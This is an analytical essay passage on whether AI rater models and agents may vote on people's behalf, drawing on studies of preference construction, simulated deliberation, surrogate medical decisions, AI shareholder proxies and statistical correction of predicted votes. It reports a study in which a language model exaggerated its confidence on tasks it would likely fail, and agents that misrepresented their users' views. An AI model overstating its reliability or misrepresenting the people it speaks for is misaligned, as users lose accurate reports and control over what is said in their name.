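If people chose the coin flip only when they were evenly torn, splitting their votes equally should reproduce the result from when everyone had to pick a patient. An equal split gives the more popular patient 77%, which is too low, while ignoring the coin votes gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who preferred a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose, which means they leaned one way but did not want to decide on that basis.

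McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical, except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. A rater model trained on the forced choices would learn that a difference of one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, and a Borda count would give that preference full weight.

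In a second study, the researchers tried to work out why people used the coin. They gave 40 comparisons to each of 132 people and fitted several explanations to each person's answers. In the most familiar explanation, a person flips a coin when the patients are too similar. If $d$ is the difference in value between them, and $\lambda$ measures how readily the person turns to the coin, then

$$P(\text{coin})=\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{d}+e^{-d}}.$$

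With $\lambda=1$, the chance of using the coin is 58% when the patients are equal and 27% when they differ by 2. Other versions assume that people use the coin when both patients have strong claims, when both have weak ones, or when each is better in some respect.

Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the similarity explanation fitted 29 best, and the idea that both patients had strong claims fitted 22. No explanation fitted most people. The researchers fitted only 20 answers per person, so they could easily have sorted some people wrongly. But the result makes it risky to assume that everyone who declines to choose means the same thing. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving has a view and would probably accept either result, while someone who refuses to rank people's lives might object to a model doing it for them.

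### What discussion adds

In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a cross-section of the public on a question, give the participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again to measure how their opinions changed. Unlike an ordinary poll, which records what people think now, a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think under better conditions that most people never experience.

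In 2017, South Korea held a public deliberation on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel of 471 people answered before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. It recommended resuming construction. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that 57.0% of those who took a side favoured resuming at the start and 59.2% at the end.

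Those figures understate how much discussion mattered. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so about a third of the panel went from having no declared side to having one. Measured against the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Some of the undecided may have leaned one way from the start, like the people who wanted to flip a coin. Still, this is the clearest case here of people forming a view they had not reported before.

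Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce this process. They built 498 simulated participants from real first-wave survey records, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each one the real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The simulated participants answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. Each of six language models played all the participants in turn.

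| Share of those taking a side who favour resuming | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six simulations, lowest to highest | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The simulations got some things right. Where two groups of real people, such as supporters of different parties, started more than five points apart, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. When the researchers added an "undecided" option, fewer simulated participants were undecided after the debate than before it, as in the real panel. One model's starting share was also within the margin of error of the real share.

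All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. Reading the arguments made the real panel slightly more favourable to resuming construction, but made five of the six simulations less favourable. All the models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and giving the reactors invented names did not noticeably improve the match between the simulations and the real panel.

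The debate also had little effect on the totals. When each simulated participant could see only its own earlier statements, the final results were within nine points of those from debates in which participants actually exchanged statements. In another test, the models read an argument against their current position. They switched sides 81 to 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own last statement. They switched less often when it was labeled as coming from "another participant" than when it had no label. A well-argued transcript also does not prove that participants persuaded one another. In simulated debates on other Korean policies, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures of debate quality as groups in which almost half did.

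This was a hard test because each simulated participant was based on only five facts. The rater models discussed earlier often have hundreds of answers or a two-hour interview, so they might start closer to the raters' real views. The simulated debate was also much less substantial than three days with experts and moderators. When Jang and colleagues told the models which side each real person had taken at the start, the final totals came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated participants stuck to the side they were given. This result therefore does not show that models can predict the effect of discussion.

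### Choosing which answer to predict

A designer who wants models to vote on something like the reactors must decide which of a person's possible answers the models should predict.

One candidate for the existing preference is the answer people would give today, without further thought. It is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask some raters and compare their answers with the model's predictions. But over a third of the Korean panel would have said "undecided", and a model that has to pick a side would attribute to those people views they did not have. In close moral cases, the same person can also give different answers within two weeks, and the model would have to predict just one of them.

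Designers could aim instead for the answer people would give after learning and talking about the question. That seems a better basis for a serious decision, and it fits Revel and Pénigaud's demand that people consider one another's values before anyone adds up their views. Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy goes further and aims for the preferences people would have with full information. But researchers can't check such predictions against answers raters have already given. They would have to take a sample of raters through the whole process, and even then the result could depend on the materials and moderators.

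Designers must also choose the form of the question. When people choose between two road safety programmes, they tend to favour the one that saves more lives, but when they are asked what cost would make the two equally attractive, their answers tend to favour the cheaper one. Neither version is obviously neutral. Slovic quotes colleagues who compare the designers of such surveys to architects building an expression of value, not archaeologists "uncovering what is there". On this view, designers would still have to choose even with better data, because there is no original preference to find.

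Raters can make some of these choices themselves, as the food charity's participants did when they picked between their learned models and their handwritten rules. The result still depended on how the researchers presented the comparison, but each participant knew about the conflict and made the final decision about their own model.

### Whether ballots are any different

Defenders of predicted votes can reply that the preferences people express in real votes are constructed too. A referendum's wording and campaign can influence voters, and some voters make up their minds in the polling booth. If their votes still count, it seems unfair to reject predicted votes for depending on similar influences.

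The reply answers one objection, that a predicted vote is worthless simply because its rater had no settled view, since many valid votes are cast by people without one. Ballots have the advantage that everyone sees the question beforehand and can argue about it, but the operators of a virtual democracy could publish their questions and training materials.

The reply is weaker on the question of who forms the preference. Suppose a voter reaches the booth undecided, thinks about her children's electricity bills and the risk of an accident, and votes to resume construction. She has made up her own mind, and she can give her reasons, defend them to a neighbour or decide next year that she was wrong. If a model votes to resume on her behalf, she has not weighed anything, so she has no judgment of her own to defend or regret, even if the model predicts exactly what she would have decided.

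After the experiment with real money, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and pressed them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how the experimenter could drain their points. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. All 11 took a position on the conflict once they learned of it, and the researchers could not have predicted those positions from the original choices and prices alone.

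If people form their preferences by deciding, voting settles what a person thinks, which no prediction can do in advance. This would give supporters of the strict view another reason to hold that the act of voting matters beyond the information it provides.

Ownership of a preference comes in degrees, though. A voter who ticks the top box without reading it has constructed very little of a preference and may not remember the choice the next day. A rater who spent hours comparing pantries, noticed her inconsistencies and corrected her rules has a better claim to own her model's choice between two similar pantries. But she cannot yet own its vote on a question that would have made her think again.

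### Questions that leave little to construct

Slovic limits the thesis to complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, and some evidence suggests that experience reduces the problem. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Raters rarely get such feedback. A food charity could provide some by showing volunteers where their models had sent food and how far the drivers had gone.

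In the kidney studies, people answered most consistently when nearly everything they cared about favoured the same patient. A rater model is safe to use for these easy pairs, but a vote adds least there. Over 99% of the choices went to the same patient, so any one participant could have decided for everyone. In the hard pairs, people disagreed with one another, so a group would need a vote, but their own answers were also less consistent.

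Predicted votes would be most useful on questions where people disagree but each holds a firm view. Some political and religious questions are probably like this, since people have argued about them for years and know where they stand. Someone who has always opposed the death penalty is unlikely to form a new view because a ballot words the question differently. Yet even a firm value may not settle a particular proposal. A person can be certain that the climate matters and still have no idea whether to finish building two reactors. Over a third of the Korean panel had no declared side on that question before they began.

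Before letting a model vote, designers can test whether a rater's answers are firm by repeating some questions after a few weeks, asking others in two forms, and letting people say they would rather not decide. If a rater gives the same answer each time, there is a preference that a prediction on a closely related case can match. If the answer keeps changing, more training data may only produce a more precise estimate of how often the rater says yes.

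## What could authorise a model to speak for someone

A model may correctly predict a rater's firm preference and still have no authority to vote on the rater's behalf. A neighbour who has heard your views on every planning application for ten years could probably guess your vote at the residents' meeting, but she can't cast it unless you appoint her. Similarly, a system may use raters' answers for much more than they agreed to.

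### Four things a rater may have agreed to

| Agreement | What the rater accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Researchers may record these judgments | A visitor to the Moral Machine website judges imaginary crashes |
| Modelling | A program may use the judgments to predict others | A survey participant agrees to have a digital twin |
| Limited mandate | The model may vote on a stated range of questions | A food charity volunteer lets a model rank recipients for donations |
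| Open mandate | The model may vote on anything | A user lets an agent join whatever discussions it selects |

Someone who agrees to answer questions has not necessarily agreed to be modelled. When she tells a researcher which pantry should get the bread, she can see what she is revealing, but a model fitted to her answers may also estimate her views on subjects she chose not to discuss.

Modelling someone does not imply a mandate to vote on their behalf either. A twin's error about its person makes a research study a little less accurate, but if the twin votes, the error counts as that person's choice and affects other people. Someone who lets a model vote on bread deliveries can judge whether her past answers are a good guide to that subject, but she can't judge this for questions that nobody has named yet. That judgment matters because rater models predict people much less well on new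 subjects.

If a manufacturer put a system built from the Moral Machine answers into real cars, it could not claim that the website's visitors had authorised the system to decide whom to hit. The food charity's participants came closer to giving a limited mandate, because they knew what the models were for and most of them checked their own models.

An open mandate can be valid. A general power of attorney, for example, lets someone manage nearly all of another person's affairs. But people usually give that power to someone they trust to notice when a question is unusual and to ask before acting.

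### Consent that nobody gave

Designers would not need to ask raters for permission if it were enough that the raters *would* have agreed. The argument is that a model does what its rater would have done, any sensible rater would accept such help, and the rater therefore has no complaint. Some political philosophers similarly justify governments by what citizens would agree to under fair conditions.

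The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in "The Original Position", a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would accept $100 for it. On Tuesday the owner learns it is worth far more. It would be unfair for a court to make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday.

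Dworkin also explains why imagined agreements can seem persuasive. In his example, poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player has a winning hand and refuses to start again. Another replies that everyone would have agreed to start again if asked before the deal. The reply is persuasive because starting again is obviously fair, and the imagined agreement is just a way of pointing this out.

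If the operator of a virtual democracy says that raters would have agreed to it, the operator may mean that the system is fair or useful, which critics can dispute directly. If the operator means that the raters have given permission, the statement is false. The operator must also predict that a rater would accept the model before using it to predict the rater's vote.

David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017). Enoch distinguishes two things people may value in autonomy: *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over one's affairs, and *non-alienation*, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot give someone the final say, but it can show whether an action fits their commitments. For example, if an unconscious patient's faith forbids blood transfusions and the patient would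 have refused one, surgeons have a reason to avoid it even though they cannot ask.

A vote is mainly a matter of sovereignty, because it gives a person a share of the final say, and predicting the vote correctly does not give them that share. Hypothetical consent is more useful when people cannot have a say in time. A council that must divide emergency money overnight would do better to follow its residents' commitments than to ignore them, and rater models might help it do so. That would give the council a reason to consult the models, but it would still decide on its own authority.

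### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Medicine has the most experience of acting on what a person would have chosen. When patients cannot make their own decisions and have left no instructions, doctors in many countries turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a normative claim that it is right to decide that way. Better prediction helps only with the counterfactual question. Enoch's idea of non-alienation is one way to support the normative claim.

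Relatives are not very good at guessing what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In a typical study, patients said whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation during a long coma, and their surrogates separately guessed the answer. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those the patients had chosen did no better than those who were simply next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

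*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, compared surrogates with a crude rule. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why both figures are above 68%. The rule did as well as relatives who may have known the patient for decades, though it used no information about the patient's character or past.

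This result led to a proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment preferences. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences and estimate what a particular patient would want. Surrogates and doctors could then use the estimate in their decisions.

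Wendler and others asked patients whether they would want such a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Nearly 80% said yes, but most of them wanted it only as advice:

| Preferred use of the prediction | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family | 54% |
| Follow it unless the family objects | 18% |
| Follow it even if the family objects | 7% |
| Do not use it | 15% |

Even people who expected the predictor to improve accuracy rarely wanted it to make the final decision. Raters might be less cautious about bread deliveries, but operators would have to ask them to find out.

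### The trouble with group statistics

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, objects that a predictor of this kind judges a person by statistics about a group. The argument starts from a legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, but most American courts would not hold it liable on that figure alone. They would want evidence about this particular bus, such as a witness's testimony.

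Sharadin then imagines a patient who has left written instructions refusing palliative care in exactly the situation they are now in. The hospital gives it anyway, because people with the patient's characteristics have a 99.94% chance of wanting it. No defender of predictors recommends this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, overriding the instructions makes it more likely that the patient gets what they want. If the patient still has a complaint, accuracy cannot be all that matters. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by convicting a bus company on statistics alone should also be troubled by treating a patient on that basis.

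Voting officials could create the same problem by throwing out a ballot because a model gave a 99.94% probability that the voter preferred the other candidate. Almost nobody would accept that, however good the model was.

Defenders of the predictor reply that it is meant for patients who left no instructions, and that it can use whatever individual evidence exists. Relatives who know the patient was unusual can reject the prediction, unless the hospital has made it binding. The comparison with a court is also imperfect, because a court presumes that the bus company is not liable until someone proves otherwise, whereas in many of these medical cases neither treating nor withholding treatment is the default. The predictor would be most useful for patients with no relatives and no recorded wishes, since a stranger would otherwise have to guess what they wanted.

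These replies work fairly well in medicine. They work less well for a rater model that has little relevant data about its rater and falls back on the average of other people's answers, because the default for a voter who says nothing is to abstain.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) try to meet the objection by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and choices between imaginary treatments. The model could then predict that a patient would want to be kept alive even if most similar people would not.

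Some critics say a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it does not appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold machines to a higher standard than relatives. A daughter who remembers that her father wanted no ventilator can report his wish without knowing the reason for it. The reply is sound for wishes the patient stated, as the father did, but a model that has to infer a wish may need the patient's reasons to know whether the wish covers a new situation.

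Marchegiani (2026) raises a more practical objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, doctors and relatives should read it themselves, with the date and context that fine-tuning removes, since a remark about life support may have been a joke. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns from the general population but still sounds like the patient. Marchegiani would instead use a language model to find relevant statements and show them word for word, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

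Showing the patient's original words is a clear improvement when the patient has addressed the question. But much evidence is indirect, such as remarks about risk or dependence on others, and somebody still has to work out what it implies. The 2006 review gives little reason to leave that to relatives, since even those who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted no better than those who had not. A model might do this more accurately, but it would have to show the evidence behind its inference.

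Early tests suggest that models can match relatives or do slightly better. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from data likely to be in medical records, and one that added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports about 70% for GPT-4, now an old model. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

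These tests used answers to survey questions, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. In a trial with incapacitated patients, predictions would be harder to check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that such patients cannot confirm a prediction at the time, and that those who recover may have been changed by their illness. Researchers can compare methods on healthy people, but they cannot be sure what a particular unconscious patient would have wanted.

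Using personal data also raises the question of consent to modelling. A patient might be glad to get the right treatment but object to a hospital searching their old social media posts to work out which treatment that is. Where possible, Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight it should have. For patients nobody asked, they list four options: get permission from a relative, use only public information, go ahead regardless, or do not build the model. They do not choose between these, but they say hospitals should start by following existing law and ethics.

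### Where the medical parallel breaks down

Doctors use substituted judgment because the patient cannot answer. If the patient wakes up and can decide, a prediction of their choice no longer has any authority, and a doctor who kept following it would commit a serious wrong. Most raters can answer for themselves, though asking them may be expensive or slow for the operator of a virtual democracy. Being busy would not excuse a hospital from asking a conscious patient about surgery.

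The difference also changes how accurate a model has to be. In medicine, the alternative is often a relative who is right 68% of the time, so a predictor that is right 75% of the time would be an improvement. In a vote, the alternative may be to ask the rater, and a model with the same 75% accuracy would miscast a quarter of the votes, which the rater could have cast correctly. The medical comparison fits better when the rater is ill or out of reach, or when there are too many decisions to ask about.

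A medical decision mainly affects the patient, whereas a vote affects everyone in the group. A rater's consent is therefore not enough, because the other members also have a say in whether models may vote at all. Clubs already separate these two permissions. Their rules determine whether members may vote by proxy, and each absent member then signs a form to appoint a proxy.

Legal authority to make medical decisions for someone does not necessarily extend to voting for them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows other people to make medical decisions, including decisions about life-saving treatment, for someone who lacks the capacity to make them. The Act does not let anyone decide how that person votes in a public election or referendum.

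One idea from medicine does carry over well. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a personal model could draft a patient's advance instructions while the patient can still correct and approve them, so the final document would be the patient's own decision. A rater model could likewise draft a standing instruction, such as "favour the poorest areas unless the drive is over 20 km", for the rater to edit and sign. By signing, the rater would authorise votes that clearly fall under the instruction, but not votes on subjects it never mentions.

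People may want to keep adjusting the instructions they give a model that speaks for them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an agent to make medical decisions for them in five imagined scenarios. Some changed their settings between scenarios to steer the agent's reasoning, so what they would let it do depended partly on seeing new cases.

### Agents that join discussions unprompted

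Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, gives one example of an open mandate. The agent's instructions call its interview with the user a casual chat and include the line "Your background job is to learn this person's values". The agent keeps its notes in a text file that serves as its memory in every discussion.

With a limited mandate, the rater decides which subjects the model may vote on. On Habermolt, the user sets how often the agent becomes active and looks for discussions to join, but the agent chooses the subjects, and the user may not know that a discussion exists.

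Some positions in the count are defaults set by the platform rather than predictions. The Schulze method needs a complete ranking from everyone, so when an agent proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting point. The statement stays there until each agent next becomes active and moves it, so for a while the result includes rankings of a statement that neither the users nor their agents have assessed.

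Users can also ask their agent to take part in a particular discussion. The agent then interviews them about the topic before it writes an opinion. To compare these opinions with the unprompted ones, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
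| Unprompted, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with more text about their users in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar (rank correlation 0.15).

This fits the earlier evidence that language models fall back on a default when they know little about a person's view. Agents hosted elsewhere, which could run on other language models, were just as similar to one another, so the default may be common to many models. But the similar opinions could still be accurate, because users may agree with one another. The interviews also produced only 33 opinions, and users who asked for an interview may already have had stronger or more unusual views. A better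 test would be to interview users about discussions their agents had already joined, then compare their answers with what the agents wrote.

The few corrections users made show some errors. One user changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and others added views the agent had left out. These errors may come partly from the agent's instructions, which require it to open with a clear claim and forbid words such as "however", though they also require it to say when the user has no clear position. Another user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying", about the opinion attributed to them.

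When users asked the agent to rewrite an opinion, they saved a new version in nine of 12 exchanges and gave up in the other three. In one of those three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government.

### What silence proves

Habermolt users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Once a week, the platform emails them the recent action by their agent that another language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

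The number of revisions depends both on how many users the agents misrepresented and on how many of those users noticed and cared enough to act. Suppose that only misrepresented users make revisions. If the agents misrepresented nine users and eight of them acted, one of the 83 silent users has a false opinion on record. If the agents misrepresented 45 users and eight acted, 37 of the silent users do, or 45%. Both cases produce eight revisions, so that number alone doesn't show whether the agents represented the other 83 users well.

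Silence can count as consent. If the chair of a small committee proposes moving a meeting to Thursday, asks for objections and waits, the members who say nothing have agreed. They heard the proposal, knew how the chair would take their silence, and could easily have objected. A Habermolt user who never opened the email meets none of these conditions. A user who read it and did nothing has at most accepted the single action it described.

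Signing up is stronger evidence of consent than silence, since it shows that users wanted an agent to take part for them. It doesn't show that they accept each opinion the agent gives, especially on a subject that came up months later. Correcting the agent's memory is only a partial remedy, because the platform applies the change to future opinions and leaves similar mistakes in older discussions.

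A platform that wanted a firmer basis could treat an agent's opinion as a draft and count it only once the user approves it. Users who didn't respond would be counted as abstaining. This would remove much of the platform's appeal, because users would have to follow every discussion in which they wanted to be counted. As a compromise, users could approve topics in advance. The agent could act on those without asking, but would have to ask about anything else.

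### Shareholders and the duties of a proxy

Fulay and colleagues propose AI representatives for fund investors, who rarely use the say they have in how their fund votes. Some large fund managers already let investors choose a voting policy, such as one that favours environmental measures or follows religious guidelines, but only 2% of eligible investors signed up in a Vanguard pilot. Fulay and colleagues think AI representatives could do better, because investors would not have to study hundreds of proposals or accept a ready-made bundle of views.

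However, an AI representative also needs its investor to sign up and answer questions, and many of the other 98% might not bother. A fund could model them anyway from their age, income and investments, but they wouldn't have consented even to being modelled, and the predictions would rest mostly on group statistics.

Political theorists distinguish *delegates*, who do what the people they represent want, from *trustees*, who use their own judgment on those people's behalf. Fulay and colleagues describe their AI representatives as delegates, but they also hope the models will eventually predict how investors would vote with more time and knowledge. That would require a different mandate, because someone who authorises a model to vote as she would has not authorised it to vote as she might if she were better informed. The researchers suggest that a system could show investors these predictions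 and ask whether they accept them, which would turn the predictions into advice.

They also say that people must be able to authorise a representative and hold it to account. Investors would get notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct the model. The researchers describe the law on who is responsible for an AI proxy's votes as uncertain. The rules for human proxies are a useful guide to what the law might require. A person who agrees to vote someone else's shares generally takes on duties to that shareholder, and each would need an equivalent if a model did the voting:

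| Duty of a human proxy | A possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Stay within the authority given | The operator blocks votes on subjects the shareholder has not approved |
| Follow instructions | A direct instruction always overrides a prediction |
| Put the shareholder's interests first | Whoever runs the model has no stake in the result |
| Keep the shareholder informed | Notice arrives before the vote, with time to object |
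| Stop when dismissed | Withdrawal cancels every vote not yet cast |

The duty of loyalty is probably the hardest to reproduce. A fund manager may earn fees from running the pension plan of a company whose executives' pay is up for a vote. If the manager also trains the investors' models, it could favour the company through the questions or default answers it chooses, and each investor would see only a plausible explanation of one vote.

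A model cannot owe anyone duties or be sued by a shareholder, so the fund or the software company would have to take on those duties. An investor who signs up would need an agreement with one of them that states which votes the model may cast and who is liable if it casts any others.

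## How predicted votes can be checked, corrected and manipulated

An investor can hold a fund to such an agreement only if someone compares the model's votes with the ones she would have cast. Operators have two main ways to limit errors from predicted votes. They can let a model vote only when it is likely to be right, or they can collect real votes from a random sample of raters and use them to correct the total. Raters, operators and the authors of proposals may all have reasons to distort the result.

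### Handing questions back to the rater

*Abstention* means that a model casts no vote and the question returns to the person. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested the idea on 88 paid online survey takers. Each participant gave 25 facts about themselves and completed three short surveys. GPT-4o then predicted their answers, on a seven-point scale, to 43 more questions from the same sources. The model answered for the participant if it gave its prediction a probability above 75%, and otherwise the participant answered.

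The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and were off by an average of 0.97 points. The predictions they held back were off by about 1.5 points, so the confidence scores helped separate better predictions from worse ones. But the scores were probably too high. If at least 75% of the twins' answers had been exactly right, the rest would have had to be off by nearly four points on average to produce an average error of 0.97 points.

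Confidence is *calibrated* if predictions made with 75% confidence turn out right 75% of the time. An operator who doubts the confidence scores can choose the threshold for casting a vote by testing it on questions with known answers, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes. The operator finds the error rate among the answers that each threshold would let through and adds a margin for chance. Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of the votes cast to be wrong. At one threshold, the models cast 200 votes and get 12 (6%) wrong. The true rate is very probably below 10%, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, they cast 300 votes and get 27 (9%) wrong. The true rate could plausibly be 12%, so that threshold fails.

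This guarantee covers only questions like those in the test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's raw confidence can mislead when questions come from a new domain, and notes that its own calibration has no such guarantee on a new data set. The operator therefore also needs to check how similar a question is to the ones the model learned from.

A linear rater model makes that check fairly easy. Let $m$ be one option's estimated lead over another, and let $v$ be the variance of that estimate, which is large when the rater's answers reveal little about a relevant weight. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the rater prefers the leading option is

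$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right).$$

Suppose a pantry scores 1 point higher than a school breakfast club on distance and need, and the rater has never compared recipients that feed children. A model that sets the weight for feeding children to exactly zero gives the pantry an 84% chance of being the rater's choice. If the designers instead give that weight a variance of 2, the chance falls to 72%, and a system with a 75% threshold would return the question to the rater. The designers still have to choose the variance, and a language model has no short list of weights to which they could assign one.

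### Whose votes go missing

Abstention can distort a result even if every vote cast is correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters hold a common view and 200 hold a minority view. The models make confident predictions for 90% of the majority but only half of the minority, because typical people are easier to predict. The models abstain for the other 180 people, who are asked directly, and one in five replies. The final count is 736 majority votes and 120 minority votes. Turnout is high, at 86%, but the minority's share has fallen from 20% to 14%.

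An operator could reduce this distortion by choosing some of the silent people at random, making a real effort to reach them, and giving their replies extra weight to represent the silent people who weren't chosen. Leaving the silent people out would favour those whose votes the models can easily predict.

Abstention also leaves raters with much of the work that the models were supposed to save. At the rate in Chan and colleagues' study, a food charity with 100 donations a day would send each rater about 49 questions daily, so abstention suits occasional votes better than frequent ones. One researcher interviewed for the study called such mixed systems "the worst of both worlds". The participants were more favourable, but only 5.7% fully trusted their twins, and 42% wanted to monitor the twins' decisions.

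A company paid for each vote its models cast would also have a reason to exaggerate the models' confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a similar situation, in which a user reads an AI agent's confidence report and decides whether to pay it for a task or do the task herself. They prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. When a language model played the agent and was told its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

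In that game, the user finds out when a task she has handed over fails, but no one can tell a wrong predicted vote from a right one without asking the rater. An audit must therefore include some questions on which the models were confident. Auditors can also use the real votes they collect to correct the total.

### Correcting the total with a random sample

Suppose a group has $N$ members and each has a rater model. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if member $i$ would vote for option A and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the predicted vote. True support for A is then

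$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The operator knows the first term on the right, which is the average predicted vote. The second term is the average gap between real and predicted votes. Nobody knows it without asking everyone, but a random sample $s$ of $n$ members provides an estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(Y_i-f_i).$$

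Machine-learning researchers introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians had published the same formula in 1976. The average gap across all the samples the operator might draw equals the gap in the whole group, so the estimate is right on average, however bad the models are.

In the earlier example of one-sided errors, 60% of 10,000 voters supported A, but the models predicted 44%. The models wrongly counted 18% of all voters as supporting B and 2% as supporting A, so the average gap is 16 points. Adding 16 points to the predicted 44% gives an expected estimate of 60%.

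The precision of the estimate depends on how much the gap varies from person to person. Its variance is $0.18+0.02-0.16^2=0.1744$, while the variance of the votes themselves is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. With 400 real votes, the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1744}{400}}\approx 2.1\text{ points}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{400}}\approx 2.4\text{ points},$$

with and without the predictions. An ordinary poll would need about 550 people to be as precise as the corrected estimate, so the predictions are worth about 150 extra real votes. That is a useful saving, but the real votes do most of the work. The 400 votes alone would almost always identify the right winner, whereas the 10,000 predictions alone identify the wrong one.

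Poor predictions can make this estimate less precise than the sample alone. If 30% of the predictions were wrong, equally often in each direction, the gap would have a variance of 0.30, which is more than 0.24. Mozer describes a refinement that gives the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}f_i\right).$$

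Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original formula, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the predictions. The best value in the example is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. The predictions then help as much as about 280 extra votes would.

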